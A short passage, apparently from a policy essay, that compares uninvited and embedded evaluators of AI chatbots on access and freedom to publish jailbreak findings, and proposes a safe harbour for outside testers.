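| Embedded access | The evaluator, but the company can restrict evidence | An invitation |

An uninvited evaluator has more freedom to publish than METR or Transluce. It can describe every successful jailbreak without sending the company a draft, as long as the GDPR, copyright and criminal law allow it. But the company may close its account before it finishes testing. Embedded evaluators have much more secure access, but the company can restrict the evidence they publish. Combining the two approaches would work better than either alone. Embedded teams could examine internal models and records, while a safe harbour protected outsiders who test the chatbots the public uses.
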